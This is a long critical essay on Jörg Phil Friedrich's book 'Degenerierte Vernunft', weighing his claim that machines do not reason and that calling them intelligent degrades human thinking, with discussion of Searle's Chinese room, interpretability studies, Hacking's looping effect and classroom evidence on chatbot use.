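# Jörg Phil Friedrich's thesis that calling machines intelligent degrades human reason

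## Friedrich's book and his case that machines do not reason

*Degenerierte Vernunft: Künstliche Intelligenz und die Natur des Denkens* ("Degenerate Reason: Artificial Intelligence and the Nature of Thinking") is a 125-page philosophical essay by the German author Jörg Phil Friedrich. The Munich publisher Claudius released it in 2023, the year after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared. Friedrich argues that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not reason, however fluently they talk, and that the modern idea of reason has become too narrow. Together, the two claims suggest a worry that people who credit a machine with reason may come to see human reason as a sort of machinery, and then start to think accordingly. The worry depends on the claim about machines, because if chatbots do reason, it is hard to see how saying so would degrade anyone.

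Friedrich, born in 1965, studied physics and meteorology and took his degree in meteorology in 1989. He began studying philosophy only after the turn of the millennium and went on to earn a master's degree in it. He is also an IT entrepreneur. His earlier books include *Kritik der vernetzten Vernunft* ("Critique of Networked Reason", 2012), which he addressed to "inhabitants of the net", and a survey of the philosophy of science in which he asks whether the sciences really proceed scientifically. In *Der plausible Gott* ("The Plausible God", 2019), he defended belief in a creator as plausible, though he admitted that he does not share it. He returned to the subject in a 2024 essay, *Der plausible Gott und die Hoffnung in der Krise*.

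In his 2019 book, Friedrich held that a human subject, who can say "I", find things beautiful and consult a conscience, does not reduce to mere matter. He was therefore unlikely to count an arrangement of processors as a mind even before he considered ChatGPT, though this doesn't make the later book's argument about machines circular.

Jürgen Riethmüller's (2024) review of *Degenerierte Vernunft* in the journal *MEDIENwissenschaft* outlines the book's argument in order and quotes its central passages with page numbers. Friedrich starts with the distinction between "artificial" and "natural", then discusses the concepts of intelligence and reason. He explains how AI systems work, discusses the Turing test, and separates the "weak" AI of today's generative systems from the "strong" AI of older fantasies. He gives his verdict on the machines around page 71. He then turns to the degenerate reason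 of the title, pays tribute to the "wild beauty of natural reason" (p. 105), and looks ahead to strong AI. Friedrich hopes that the machines will prompt people to reconsider what human intelligence consists of (p. 11). He does not think it consists of creativity.

### Intelligence as the practice of understanding

Friedrich defines intelligence as what "would be [...] the practice of understanding" (p. 27) and adds that it "evidently goes beyond reason" (p. 28). He finds that people largely use the two words as synonyms in general discussion (p. 33).

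Friedrich's case depends almost entirely on "understanding". In an interview published by Helfer and Steffen (2025), Thorsten Helfer proposes a different test: a system is artificially intelligent if it is artificial and can interact with its environment in a way that appears like human intelligence. A good chatbot can meet Helfer's definition by appearing intelligent in this way, but appearance alone is never enough for Friedrich's. The two could agree on every fact about a chatbot's behaviour and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, so some of the public dispute over "intelligent machines" is about the meaning of a word. Some of it is also about whether chatbots understand anything, which neither definition answers.

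Friedrich's distinction between reason and intelligence also leaves a gap in his argument. If intelligence is reason plus something more, showing that machines lack intelligence does not show that they lack reason, because they might lack only the additional part. Riethmüller asks how, and by virtue of what, intelligence goes beyond reason, and he finds no answer in the book. To make the case that machines do not reason, Friedrich needs to add that reason also requires understanding what the reasoning is about. He would probably accept this, since his verdict on the machines distinguishes them from both human reason and human intelligence in a single sentence.

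### The appeal to what "we" mean

Friedrich reaches his definitions by asking what "we" mean when we use a word. He had used this method before in *Der plausible Gott*, which opens with the question whether God exists but turns at once to whether the people who argue about it mean the same thing by "exist". Most people will say that the meaning is perfectly clear, but they run into difficulties when they try to explain it. So Friedrich collects near-synonyms, tests the word on easy cases (a notebook computer and a vase of tulips on his table), then on harder ones such as institutions and fictions, and keeps the account that fits them all.

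Riethmüller thinks this is too thin a basis for a book about reason. He objects that Friedrich never takes Descartes, Kant or the poststructuralist critics of reason as his frame of reference. Friedrich relies instead on what "we" understand by a word, which amounts to everyday usage as he hears it. The book also leaves out the current philosophical debate about AI, much of which is American.

There is a decent reply to this objection, but it covers only half of the book. Friedrich's larger thesis concerns a public word and its effect on the people who use it. Someone who wants to know what readers understand when a newspaper calls a program intelligent has to begin with what those readers mean by "intelligent", and Kant's definition of reason would not help with that. (A survey would be better evidence than one author's sense of the word, but that is a complaint about execution.) This reply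 defends Friedrich's account of what the word suggests but doesn't support his claim that machines lack what the word stands for. Other people's work on the nature of reason might have helped him make that case.

Kettner, in *Die künstliche und die natürliche Intelligenz der Gesellschaft*, separates three ways of talking about intelligence. Philosophers have called rational beings "intelligences", psychologists study how much intelligence particular people and animals have, and engineers talk about machine intelligence. Popular and promotional versions of the engineers' talk now set the tone in the mass media, which partly supports Friedrich, since this is roughly what he fears has happened to the word. But the three usages also mean that there is no single "we" whose usage he can consult.

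Usage also changes. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century one would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted", which was a couple of decades too early. If ordinary speakers now say, without irony, that a chatbot thought about their question, then an appeal to what "we" mean starts to support the opposite of Friedrich's conclusion. He has to hold that speakers are wrong by the standard of what they would say on reflection. That position is respectable, but it needs an argument that doesn't rest on usage.

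Friedrich's own 2019 criterion sharpens the point. He concluded that it is reasonable to accept that something exists if we can make sense of people's successful behaviour only by supposing that they are convinced of it with good reason. A programmer might tell an AI model what she wants, ask why it chose one approach over another, clear up a misunderstanding and end up with working software. She succeeds while treating the model as something that understands. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on the success of treating things this way, which he called taking the "intentional stance". Friedrich can answer that the way the machine works explains the success, so there is no need to suppose that it understands. This is a good answer, and it makes the whole dispute about mechanisms rather than words.

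### From the Turing test to the Chinese room

Turing proposed his test as a way to avoid that dispute. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to tell which is which. The philosopher Daniel Martin Feige, quoted in an essay on the website vordenker, says Turing replaced the question whether machines can think with the question whether we can tell their text from a person's. German critics objected before ChatGPT that the test leaves out understanding, an objection that appears in FIfF's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), a review of an essay collection. A machine has since passed the test. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges held five-minute conversations and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a human character, as the human 73 per cent of the time.

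This result is awkward for Descartes, and it makes his absence from Friedrich's book look less damaging. *Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache* (2024), a popular book from the dictionary publisher Duden, begins its first chapter with Descartes's comparison of people and machines. Descartes thought that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer the sense of whatever someone said to it. He based his case on this limit in performance, which machines have since overcome.

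Friedrich relies on an argument that makes no such bet. The American philosopher John Searle published it in 1980, and it goes as follows.

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English.
2. People outside pass in slips with Chinese writing. To Searle the characters are only shapes.
3. The rulebook tells him which shapes to send back in response to which, and nowhere does it tell him what any of them means.
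4. The rules are so good, and he gets so quick at following them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The slips were questions, though he does not know that.
5. He still understands no Chinese.
6. A computer running a program does nothing that he has not done: it handles symbols by their form. So running a program, whatever the program, is not enough for understanding.

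Searle aimed this argument at what he called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools. The labels don't describe how capable a system is, so one that outperformed every living mathematician would still be weak AI if it understood nothing.

Zoennchen cites a newer thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) to support the point that processing language is not the same as understanding it. A very clever octopus taps a cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages that two castaways exchange, and begins to answer in place of one of them. It manages small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other castaway, who begs for advice on fighting it off with some sticks. The octopus has never met a bear or a stick, and its reply exposes the deception.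 Like Descartes, Bender and Koller tied their argument to a prediction about what machines would be unable to do, but language models now routinely handle such requests. Searle's argument does not depend on such a prediction, because he assumed from the start that the room's Chinese was flawless.

Friedrich writes that after more than four decades, we have to agree with Searle's intuition (pp. 71f.). He argues that we can learn nothing about what makes up human reason from how AI systems work, because their output is produced differently and follows different principles from what we regard as a person's reasonable thinking. He compares this to animal training. A circus animal gives a seemingly right answer to a question that we think requires a rational being, but it does not know what it is doing or what its answer means to us. Despite his objections, Riethmüller is convinced by this part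 and agrees that ChatGPT's chatter is communication without meaning.

Friedrich's reasoning differs somewhat from Searle's. Searle argued that handling symbols is not enough for understanding, whether or not it resembles what brains do. Friedrich, in the passage Riethmüller quotes, emphasises the lack of resemblance, arguing that because machines work on other principles, what they do has nothing to do with human intelligence. That does not follow by itself, since aeroplanes work on other principles than birds and still fly. Friedrich also has to claim that reason, unlike flight, consists in a certain kind of process and not in a result. His definition of intelligence as a *practice* points that way, as does, less directly, Krämer's Cologne lecture (2024), *Die Nicht-Vernunft der Chatbots* ("The Non-Reason of Chatbots"). In it, the Berlin philosopher describes chatbots as producers of text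 that is plausible to human understanding, which attributes the understanding to the reader.

### The systems reply and functionalism

The best-known answer to Searle is the "systems reply". Its defenders agree that the man in the room knows no Chinese, but say he is only one component of a system that does understand it, made up of the man, rulebook, boxes and slips. Searle retorted that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, outside the room. He would then be the whole system and still not know what a single character means. His opponents replied that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the English-speaking one couldn't report on what the other understands. Each side finds the other's description of the case absurd, and nothing further in the thought experiment could settle the dispute.

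Many who take the systems reply seriously are functionalists. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing and avoidance, whether it occurs in neurons or silicon. If functionalism is true, Friedrich cannot infer anything from the fact that machines consist of chips and brains of cells. Functionalism directly conflicts with his 2019 view that the subject does not reduce to matter, or at least with any attempt to use that view as a premise.

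But functionalism also supports part of Friedrich's case. Ned Block pointed out in 1981 that a machine could in principle hold a conversation by looking up every reply in an astronomically large table of prepared ones. Almost nobody would call this machine intelligent, even though its behaviour would be perfect. So even people who think the material is irrelevant to intelligence have reason to care about the inner process. Friedrich and a functionalist can agree that a trained routine is not reason, and then examine whether that is what the machines have.

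In 2019, Friedrich himself supplied a scale for how firmly anyone may assert that machines do not reason. A conviction counts as knowledge if no competent listener can find a reasonable objection to its grounds. It is merely plausible if listeners can follow its grounds but can also give respectable grounds against it. That machines do not reason is merely plausible on this scale, because the systems reply remains unrefuted, but the tone of pages 71 and 72 is more confident than that.

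### The trained animal and the theorem

In 2023 the comparison with a circus animal matched many people's experience of chatbots, which were glib and made elementary mistakes. The machines have since changed a great deal. In July 2024 AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, including one that only five contestants solved. People first translated the problems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean too. Outside mathematics, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the best public model of the time at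 about an hour and found that this figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, any such figure is soon out of date.

None of this refutes Searle, whose thought experiment already assumes perfect performance. No achievement could count as evidence against an argument about process, which is a strength of the argument but also a reason for some suspicion.

The comparison with a trained animal is easier to challenge. Around 1904 a horse in Berlin, Clever Hans, tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading tiny involuntary movements of the people watching him; when nobody in view knew the answer, the horse failed. A "seemingly right answer" of this kind depends on an audience that already knows the right one. AlphaProof had no such audience, because Lean only checks whether each step follows and holds no solution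 that a system could read off. A proof that passes this mechanical check is also more than seemingly right.

Friedrich could fall back on a weaker claim. Engineers do train language models somewhat as circus trainers train animals. They adjust billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text well, then adjust them further by rewarding the answers they want. Blind processes can also produce astonishing things if something selects among the results. The eye evolved without any understanding of optics, and a machine that generates attempts at a proof and keeps those that pass a proof checker might be doing something similar. Whether that is all it does depends on what happens inside the model as it generates the attempts.

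Interpretability researchers, who study a network's internal workings, have begun to find out how models produce their answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers swapped these for features of California, it answered "Sacramento". When writing a rhyming couplet, the model activated candidate words for the end of the second line before starting that line, then built the line to end on one of them. A conditioned response has no intermediate steps that one could swap with predictable effect. On this evidence, Friedrich's comparison with a trained animal is wrong about the process he wanted it to illustrate. However, the method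 gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

One finding from the same work supports Friedrich. The model correctly added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it produced a description of the carry-the-one method taught in school, which was not how it had computed the sum. The phrase "does not know what it is doing" fits this case rather well, but it also fits people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which people gave confident but mistaken explanations of their own choices, and no one concluded that the subjects could not reason.

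Researchers at Anthropic had found similar order earlier. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which stood for one recognisable thing. One feature became active when the Golden Gate Bridge was mentioned in English or other languages, or shown in a picture. When the researchers amplified it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A functionalist would hope to find inner parts like these, with definite jobs and combining in steps, in something that reasons. Searle would not be persuaded, because he would see a feature that activates for Texas as another symbol in the Chinese room, one that means Texas only to the researcher who labelled it.

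The animal comparison still holds in one respect, which is that the machine does not know what its answer means *to us*. A proof matters to the mathematicians who wanted to know whether the theorem was true, but as far as anyone can show, nothing matters to the model. Friedrich might do better to build on differences of this kind, which do not depend on how well the machine performs or how many steps it takes. Eva Schmidt, a philosopher at TU Dortmund, offers one in *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025). Following Helen Steward, she describes human actions as exercises of "two-way powers": someone in front of an open fridge can reach for the apple juice or leave it, whereas a glass breaks whenever it is hit hard enough. She thinks current AI systems plausibly lack such powers. A determinist will object that prior causes settle what the person does, just as they settle whether the glass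 breaks. Schmidt's claim is also about action, so Friedrich would have to show that understanding needs the same freedom. A circus animal may well have that freedom, since a horse can refuse to perform.

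## What "degenerate reason" means and how the argument runs

Friedrich's title could describe what a chatbot produces, a reduced form of real reason. It could describe the reason of modern people, which had already shrunk to its technical and calculating part before anyone built a chatbot, so that AI is a product of the shrinkage. Or it could describe a harm still under way, in which people narrow human reason by calling machines intelligent.

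Riethmüller applies the phrase to the AI systems. He writes that, for Friedrich, their degenerate reason is the logical consequence of a reduced, "scientistic" rationality, drunk on new technology. (Scientism is the belief that the methods of natural science are the only route to knowledge.) On this account, the machines' reason is degenerate because their makers' rationality had already been reduced. Riethmüller quotes nothing from the book that blames the word "intelligent" for narrowing anyone's thinking. The closest passage is Friedrich's remark that people mostly use "intelligence" and "reason" as synonyms, which describes a habit of speech but not its effects. The claim that the label does harm is therefore a reconstruction from Friedrich's diagnosis and only partly his own.

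The quoted passages also don't explain "degenerate". In mathematics, a degenerate case still satisfies a definition but has lost features that the general case has. Three points on a straight line, for example, form a degenerate triangle, which encloses no area. Friedrich studied physics and will know this sense. It suits his view that chatbots have the right outline but nothing inside. But a degenerate triangle is still a triangle, whereas Friedrich holds that what the machines do is unrelated to human intelligence. The everyday sense, decline from a better state, can fit people but not a machine that never had reason, so neither sense fits both the machines and their makers.

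### The argument in five steps

The degradation thesis is the worry that crediting machines with reason degrades human thinking. The argument below is a rough reconstruction, and its steps and wording are not Friedrich's own.

1. People call machines intelligent because of how well they perform.
2. The public treats being intelligent and having reason as the same thing.
3. The performance of machines therefore becomes the measure of reason.
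4. People shape their own thinking to fit that measure.
5. What they lose by doing so is valuable.

The last step depends on Friedrich's claim that machines lack understanding, which is not in the list. If machines understood what they wrote, people could measure themselves against machines without neglecting understanding.

John McCarthy and three colleagues, who founded the field, did tie the word "intelligence" to performance when they introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955. Their proposal, which sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, described the problem as making a machine behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". But the date is awkward for the thesis, because machines had hardly shown any such behaviour by then. Companies have since had good commercial reasons to keep the name. When machines did begin to perform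 well, people often stopped calling them intelligent.

Friedrich relies on his own sense of the language when he claims that the public equates intelligence with reason, and his method of trying words out on easy cases gives a different result. A German parent tells a child climbing onto the roof to be *vernünftig* (reasonable), not to be intelligent. Most people can think of an intelligent swindler. Popular writing on AI also distinguishes the two. According to the blurb of *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* by Precht, one of Germany's best-known philosophical authors, AI has a fair amount to do with intelligence, hardly anything to do with understanding (*Verstand*) and nothing at all to do with reason. This ranks reason above intelligence, the reverse of Friedrich's order.

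Product names support Friedrich's argument better than ordinary speech does. Since 2024, AI companies have sold "reasoning models", which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These companies attribute reason to machines directly, so even people who never confused intelligence with reason now encounter the claim. This makes the argument's step about synonyms less necessary.

### Flying, chess and the looping effect

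The word "flying" is an obvious counterexample to the idea that using the same word for two things means judging them by the same standard. People readily extended the verb to aeroplanes without concluding that swallows fly badly because they are slower, and the way swallows fly did not change. People also say that passengers "fly" to Lisbon, without crediting them with the abilities of a bird.

Unlike swallows, people know what others call them. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people respond to how others classify them, and that the classification then has to change to keep up. One of his main cases of this "looping effect" was multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists revived the diagnosis, and their patients at first had two or three personalities. Within a decade, by Hacking's account, the average was seventeen. Patients had learned from the diagnosis how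 to be ill, and doctors then changed their picture of the illness to fit what they saw in those patients.

Hacking's work makes it credible that a label can change how people think, but it does not quite fit this case. The psychiatrists were classifying their patients, whereas someone who calls a chatbot intelligent is classifying only the chatbot. A loop can start only if someone applies the machine's standard to people, and that person probably needs some authority over them, as a teacher or employer has. Otherwise, people can live comfortably alongside a superior machine, just as sprinters still race each other even though cars are faster.

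Chess players already measure their thinking against machines and adapt it to them. Chess websites score players' accuracy by comparing their moves with a computer engine's choices, and serious players train with engines so they can find the moves an engine would find. But players adopted this standard because engines play better, and they would have done so whether or not anyone called the engines intelligent. Adopting it has also made them stronger players, so chess supports the steps in Friedrich's argument about measuring and adapting, but not the one about loss.

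Psychologists were defining a mental capacity by performance before AI existed. In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, is what the tests test. His definition shows how easily a measure can replace the thing it was meant to measure. It also suggests that if AI now leads people to define intelligence by performance, it is continuing an existing practice.

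A stronger alternative explanation is that any harm comes from using the machines, not from calling them intelligent. Filk (2026), in *Die Sprachmaschine als kulturstiftendes Medium*, reviews *Sprachmaschinen* ("Language Machines") by the media philosopher Roberto Simanowski. He highlights Simanowski's complaint that AI blocks our way to knowledge by supplying the answer itself, which leaves people with less say over what they know. In November 2026 Simanowski gave a lecture in Jena, *Der neue Teufelspakt mit der KI und seine Allmählichkeitsschäden* ("The New Devil's Pact with AI and Its Gradual Damage"), on whether chatbots wean people off reading, writing and thinking. None of this depends on what people call the machine. Someone who dismisses ChatGPT as mere autocomplete but lets it write every letter misses the same practice as an admirer who does so. The label could still contribute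 to the harm indirectly, if people hand over more work to a machine they believe to be intelligent.

### What people would lose

To show that people would lose something by thinking more like machines, Friedrich needs to describe the reason they would be giving up. He appears to do so late in the book, when he praises "the wild beauty of natural reason" (p. 105). Riethmüller calls this an invocation and reports no accompanying argument. "Wild" suggests thinking that follows no fixed procedure and takes up questions nobody has set it. In *Kritik der vernetzten Vernunft*, Friedrich titled one section "Wilderness Becomes Nature", shortly after another on grasping reality, so he may regard nature as wilderness that people have made sense of. On this reading, which rests on little more than a heading, a reason that is both natural and wild would still have things to make sense of.

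The idea of instrumental reason gives a firmer answer. Instrumental reason finds efficient means to given ends without judging the ends. A person who can reason only in this way can work out the cheapest way to fill a hospital's beds but cannot ask whether the patients should be there. If people become less able to judge ends, the loss is serious.

However, what is disappearing might be less valuable than reason. Schubert (2026), in *Kritische Theorie und künstliche Intelligenz*, compares AI's effect to the one the critic Walter Benjamin attributed to photography and film in 1936. Benjamin argued that technical reproduction destroyed the artwork's "aura", and he saw something liberating in this because the aura had come from ritual, not from any property of the work. Schubert suggests that machines that reproduce intelligence may demystify human thinking in the same way. Weber (2025), in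 *Künstliche Intelligenz und Kränkung*, likewise allows that what feels like a loss may be the realization that we are not special. He cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's thought that people can see how wonderful the world is without exalting themselves.

These replies work against anyone who mourns human uniqueness, but they do not address the ability to judge ends, which would be worth keeping even if humans were not the only ones who had it. A critic would have to argue that AI leaves this ability intact or strengthens it. The philosopher Markus Gabriel believes AI can improve our moral judgement, and he explains why in an interview with the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger*, Frank's *Interview mit Markus Gabriel*.

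### The passage on creativity

Friedrich does not want to protect creativity. He writes that humanity may have misunderstood its own nature because it admired certain works as the highest achievements of human creativity (pp. 8f.). In his account, people came to pursue procedures and aims for their own sake because they thought them especially creative or masterly. Now that a machine can produce something comparable, he continues, we can recognise that what seemed so special was in the end a *Spielerei* (playing about), a distraction and a wrong turning that hid what really makes us human. Riethmüller contrasts this with the poet Schiller, who praised the aesthetic sphere and held in 1795 that people are fully human only when they play. Riethmüller calls Friedrich's thesis a strong one, on which opinions may certainly differ.

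Here the machine helps people correct a mistake about human beings, whereas in the degradation thesis it reinforces one. Friedrich's hope for a rethinking of human intelligence (p. 11) is an example of the first effect. Both effects are possible because people can respond to the same machine in different ways. After seeing a computer write a decent sonnet, one person might conclude that poets are a kind of computer, while another might conclude that producing decent sonnets was never the point of poetry.

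The Frankfurt philosopher Theodor W. Adorno described both effects in a 1964 radio talk, which Hayner (2025) quotes at length in *Maschinendämmerung*. Adorno said that computers make people see how empty formalised thinking is, because they do some of it better than the people who were proud of it. He said that people who still devote themselves to such thinking become less perfect copies of the machines. He added that the humane purpose of computers would be to take over enough of people's thinking to free them for knowledge that is not already implicit in what they know.

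So the two halves of Friedrich's position are consistent, but they cannot both describe what people usually do. His hope is no reason to expect the better response, and the precedent is not encouraging. Hayner recalls that in 1965, the year of an exhibition of computer graphics in Stuttgart, a report in *Der Spiegel* predicted that computers would write poetry and compose sonatas. The philosopher Max Bense told the magazine that the artists were annoyed and felt their creative possibilities were threatened. Sixty years later many artists feel the same, and there has been no general rethinking in between.

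The passage on creativity also looks like a case of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as real intelligence, or as essentially human, once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up as "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Schubert finds scholars since the 1950s defending human thought by listing what computers still cannot do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and reissued it twenty years later as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. This habit also counts against the degradation thesis, because people who keep revising their definition of intelligence to exclude machines are refusing to measure reason by what machines can do.

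Redrawing the line is not always a fallacy. In 1996, after the computer Deep Blue won a game against the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He had learned that a machine can bypass the thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". He added that this did not make Kasparov any less of a deep thinker.

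Friedrich's conclusion is stronger, and it doesn't follow. If a machine can paint a comparable picture without understanding anything, then the picture alone doesn't prove understanding, but the human painter may still have understood a great deal. Friedrich defines intelligence as a practice, so we should be able to infer nothing about that practice from a similar product made in a different way. He says something close to this some sixty pages later. A charitable reader could take him to be attacking only the cult of the finished masterpiece. That would be a sensible target, and his complaint about procedures and aims points towards it. But when he calls the achievements themselves a wrong turning, he judges what matters in human life by what a machine can produce. He is therefore still measuring people against the machine, except that he devalues what it can match.

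### Precursors and a contemporary

Riethmüller complains that Friedrich leaves out earlier critics of the modern world's one-sided, technical rationality, naming Herbert Marcuse and Ludwig Klages. Klages, a German philosopher and an antisemite, argued in *Der Geist als Widersacher der Seele* ("The Spirit as Adversary of the Soul", 1929–1932) that the calculating intellect had invaded life from outside and was destroying it. Klages wanted less intellect, whereas Friedrich wants a broader idea of reason. Still, Friedrich's praise of the wild beauty of the natural sounds a little like Klages, and a page explaining the difference would have been useful.

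Max Horkheimer, Adorno's colleague, came closer to Friedrich's idea. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) he distinguished reason that can judge ends from "subjective" reason, which only fits means to them, and argued that the second had driven out the first. Schubert quotes his image of a machine that has thrown off its pilot and races blindly into space, with reason becoming irrational and stupid at the moment of its perfection. Horkheimer is describing degenerate reason in people, though he doesn't use the term. In 1944, in a passage of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* that Hayner quotes, he and Adorno had already described the step in which people shape their thinking to machines. They wrote that thought turns into an automatic process and imitates the machine it produces, so that the machine can finally replace it.

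Schubert finds Horkheimer one-sided, because technical thinking has also brought knowledge, freedom and medical care. He quotes the philosopher Peter Bulthaup, who held that educated people and "stupid technicians" have the same mind in different forms. The objection also applies to Friedrich. An engineer who works out whether a bridge will stand has not lost part of her reason, and she may also argue about whether the town needs the bridge. Her reason would be "degenerate" only if the technical work had left her unable to have that argument.

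Marcuse comes nearest to explaining how a measure might replace a concept. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he discussed the physicist Percy Bridgman's rule that a concept means only the operations by which we apply it, so that "length" means what we do when we measure length. Marcuse argued that this habit had spread from physics into thought about society and was depriving people of the concepts they needed to criticise society. Turing's test likewise replaces a concept with a procedure.

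Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, anticipated Friedrich's argument most fully. He wrote ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. He was more alarmed when some psychiatrists proposed automating therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he asked what such psychiatrists must think they are doing when they treat a patient. If a simple program seemed to them a fair start on the job, they must already have regarded a therapist as someone who processes information and follows rules. Weizenbaum drew on Horkheimer, distinguished judgement from calculation, and held that computers had reinforced older pressures to see human beings as mechanical. His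 account combines the claim that reason had already shrunk with the claim that machines shrink it further, and it includes an example, which the reconstruction of Friedrich's argument lacks.

Little of Friedrich's diagnosis is therefore new, but his verdict on art is more distinctive. Adorno looked to art to preserve something other than instrumental thinking, and Hayner still does. Friedrich gives up that hope and looks for the human element only in understanding.

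In 2026 the philosopher and biographer Rüdiger Safranski raised a related worry in his German bestseller *Die vierte Kränkung* ("The Fourth Offence"). The title adds AI to the three blows to human pride that Freud listed, from Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis. The phrase that we humanise AI and devalue ourselves in the process is a newspaper's wording, from the headline of an article about Safranski, Schütt's *Wie wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten* (2026). According to an English summary of the book, *The Fourth Offence*, Safranski reminds readers that people, unlike algorithms, are conscious, feel emotions, can reflect on their own behaviour and decide freely.

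The investor Albert Wenger (2026), in *Book Review*, objects that Safranski assumes his conclusion, because he denies machines a mind for not being alive and never says why that should matter. Wenger compares this with Alfred Russel Wallace's refusal to believe that evolution, which he discovered alongside Darwin, could have produced the human mind. He also faults Safranski for citing Searle's Chinese room as if nobody had criticised it since 1980, a complaint that also applies to Friedrich's verdict on the machines. But he praises the closing pages, where Safranski describes how the "instrumental intelligence" of machines could conflict with the "reflective intelligence" of people.

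That contrast is close to Friedrich's, but the two differ on injured pride. Safranski defends human distinction against the machine, whereas Friedrich thinks people had been proud of some of the wrong things.

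## What the thesis implies for education and public life, and what the evidence shows

Riethmüller reports no proposals from Friedrich for schools, universities, work or politics, and quotes nothing from him about them. Any implications for these areas are therefore inferences from the degradation thesis, and Friedrich might reject some of them.

The thesis is relevant to schools because teachers mark how well pupils think. Suppose a teacher sets an essay on whether voting should be compulsory and marks only the finished text. A good essay states a clear position, gives the main arguments on each side and answers the most serious objection. A chatbot can write such an essay in under a minute, and a pupil who hands it in has done well by this teacher's standard.

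A colleague sets the same essay but marks the pupil on his understanding. She looks at his drafts, asks why he dropped an argument, and asks whether his case for compulsory voting would also justify compulsory military service. He will probably get stuck if he copied the essay, but he may do very well if he used a chatbot to find objections and then thought about them.

If the thesis is right, schools will drift towards marking only the text, because people who think the chatbot reasons will take its output as the model of reasoning. But some schools were doing this long before chatbots. *Diesseits und jenseits simulierter Kompetenz* describes education as a Chinese room, after Searle's thought experiment, in which pupils receive tasks and work through them by rules they can learn. AI challenges teaching exactly where teaching already works like this. *Intelligible Texturen*, on writing in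 schools, likewise warns of schematic lessons in which pupils learn only "what the teacher wants to hear", though it adds that hardly anyone recommends this.

Today's chatbots could also answer the colleague's follow-up questions rather well, so she is still judging a performance, though one that is harder for a pupil to get from elsewhere. This need not trouble her, because she already assumes that the pupil has a mind and only wants to know whether he has grasped this argument. Her method would make sense even if Friedrich were wrong and chatbots understood everything, because the school sets the essay to make pupils think about compulsory voting. Martin Lenz, a philosopher at the FernUniversität in Hagen, makes the same point about philosophy in *Philosophie studieren mit KI* (2026), on his blog Handling Ideas. A thought can change while someone tries to put it into words, so a student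 who has a machine write the text may hand over the activity that would have produced the thought.

If the pupils who were marked on text alone argue badly some years later, there could be several reasons. The adults around them may have called chatbots intelligent so often that fluent text came to seem like all there is to thinking. The pupils may have let chatbots write for them and missed the practice. Or the school, by rewarding text that a machine could write, may have taught them to write like one, even with pen and paper. Only the first explanation would confirm the degradation thesis. The remedies also differ, because a school can change its marking without changing what anyone calls chatbots.

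### The effects of using the machines

Most of the evidence concerns the use of AI, and the best of it comes from mathematics lessons. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Over four 90-minute sessions, some classes practised with a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT, others with a tutoring version that gave hints and withheld answers, and a control group with their usual materials. All the pupils then took a test without help. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the control group but scored 17 per cent worse on the test. Those with the tutoring version solved 127 per cent more practice problems than the control group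 and did about as well on the test.

Both chatbots ran on the same model, and pupils knew both as "AI". The difference in test results therefore came from what the chatbots did, and it's hard to see how the word "intelligent" could explain it. The experiment covered one subject at one school, and the plain 2023 chatbot got about half the problems wrong. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but pupils would also find it easier to rely on.

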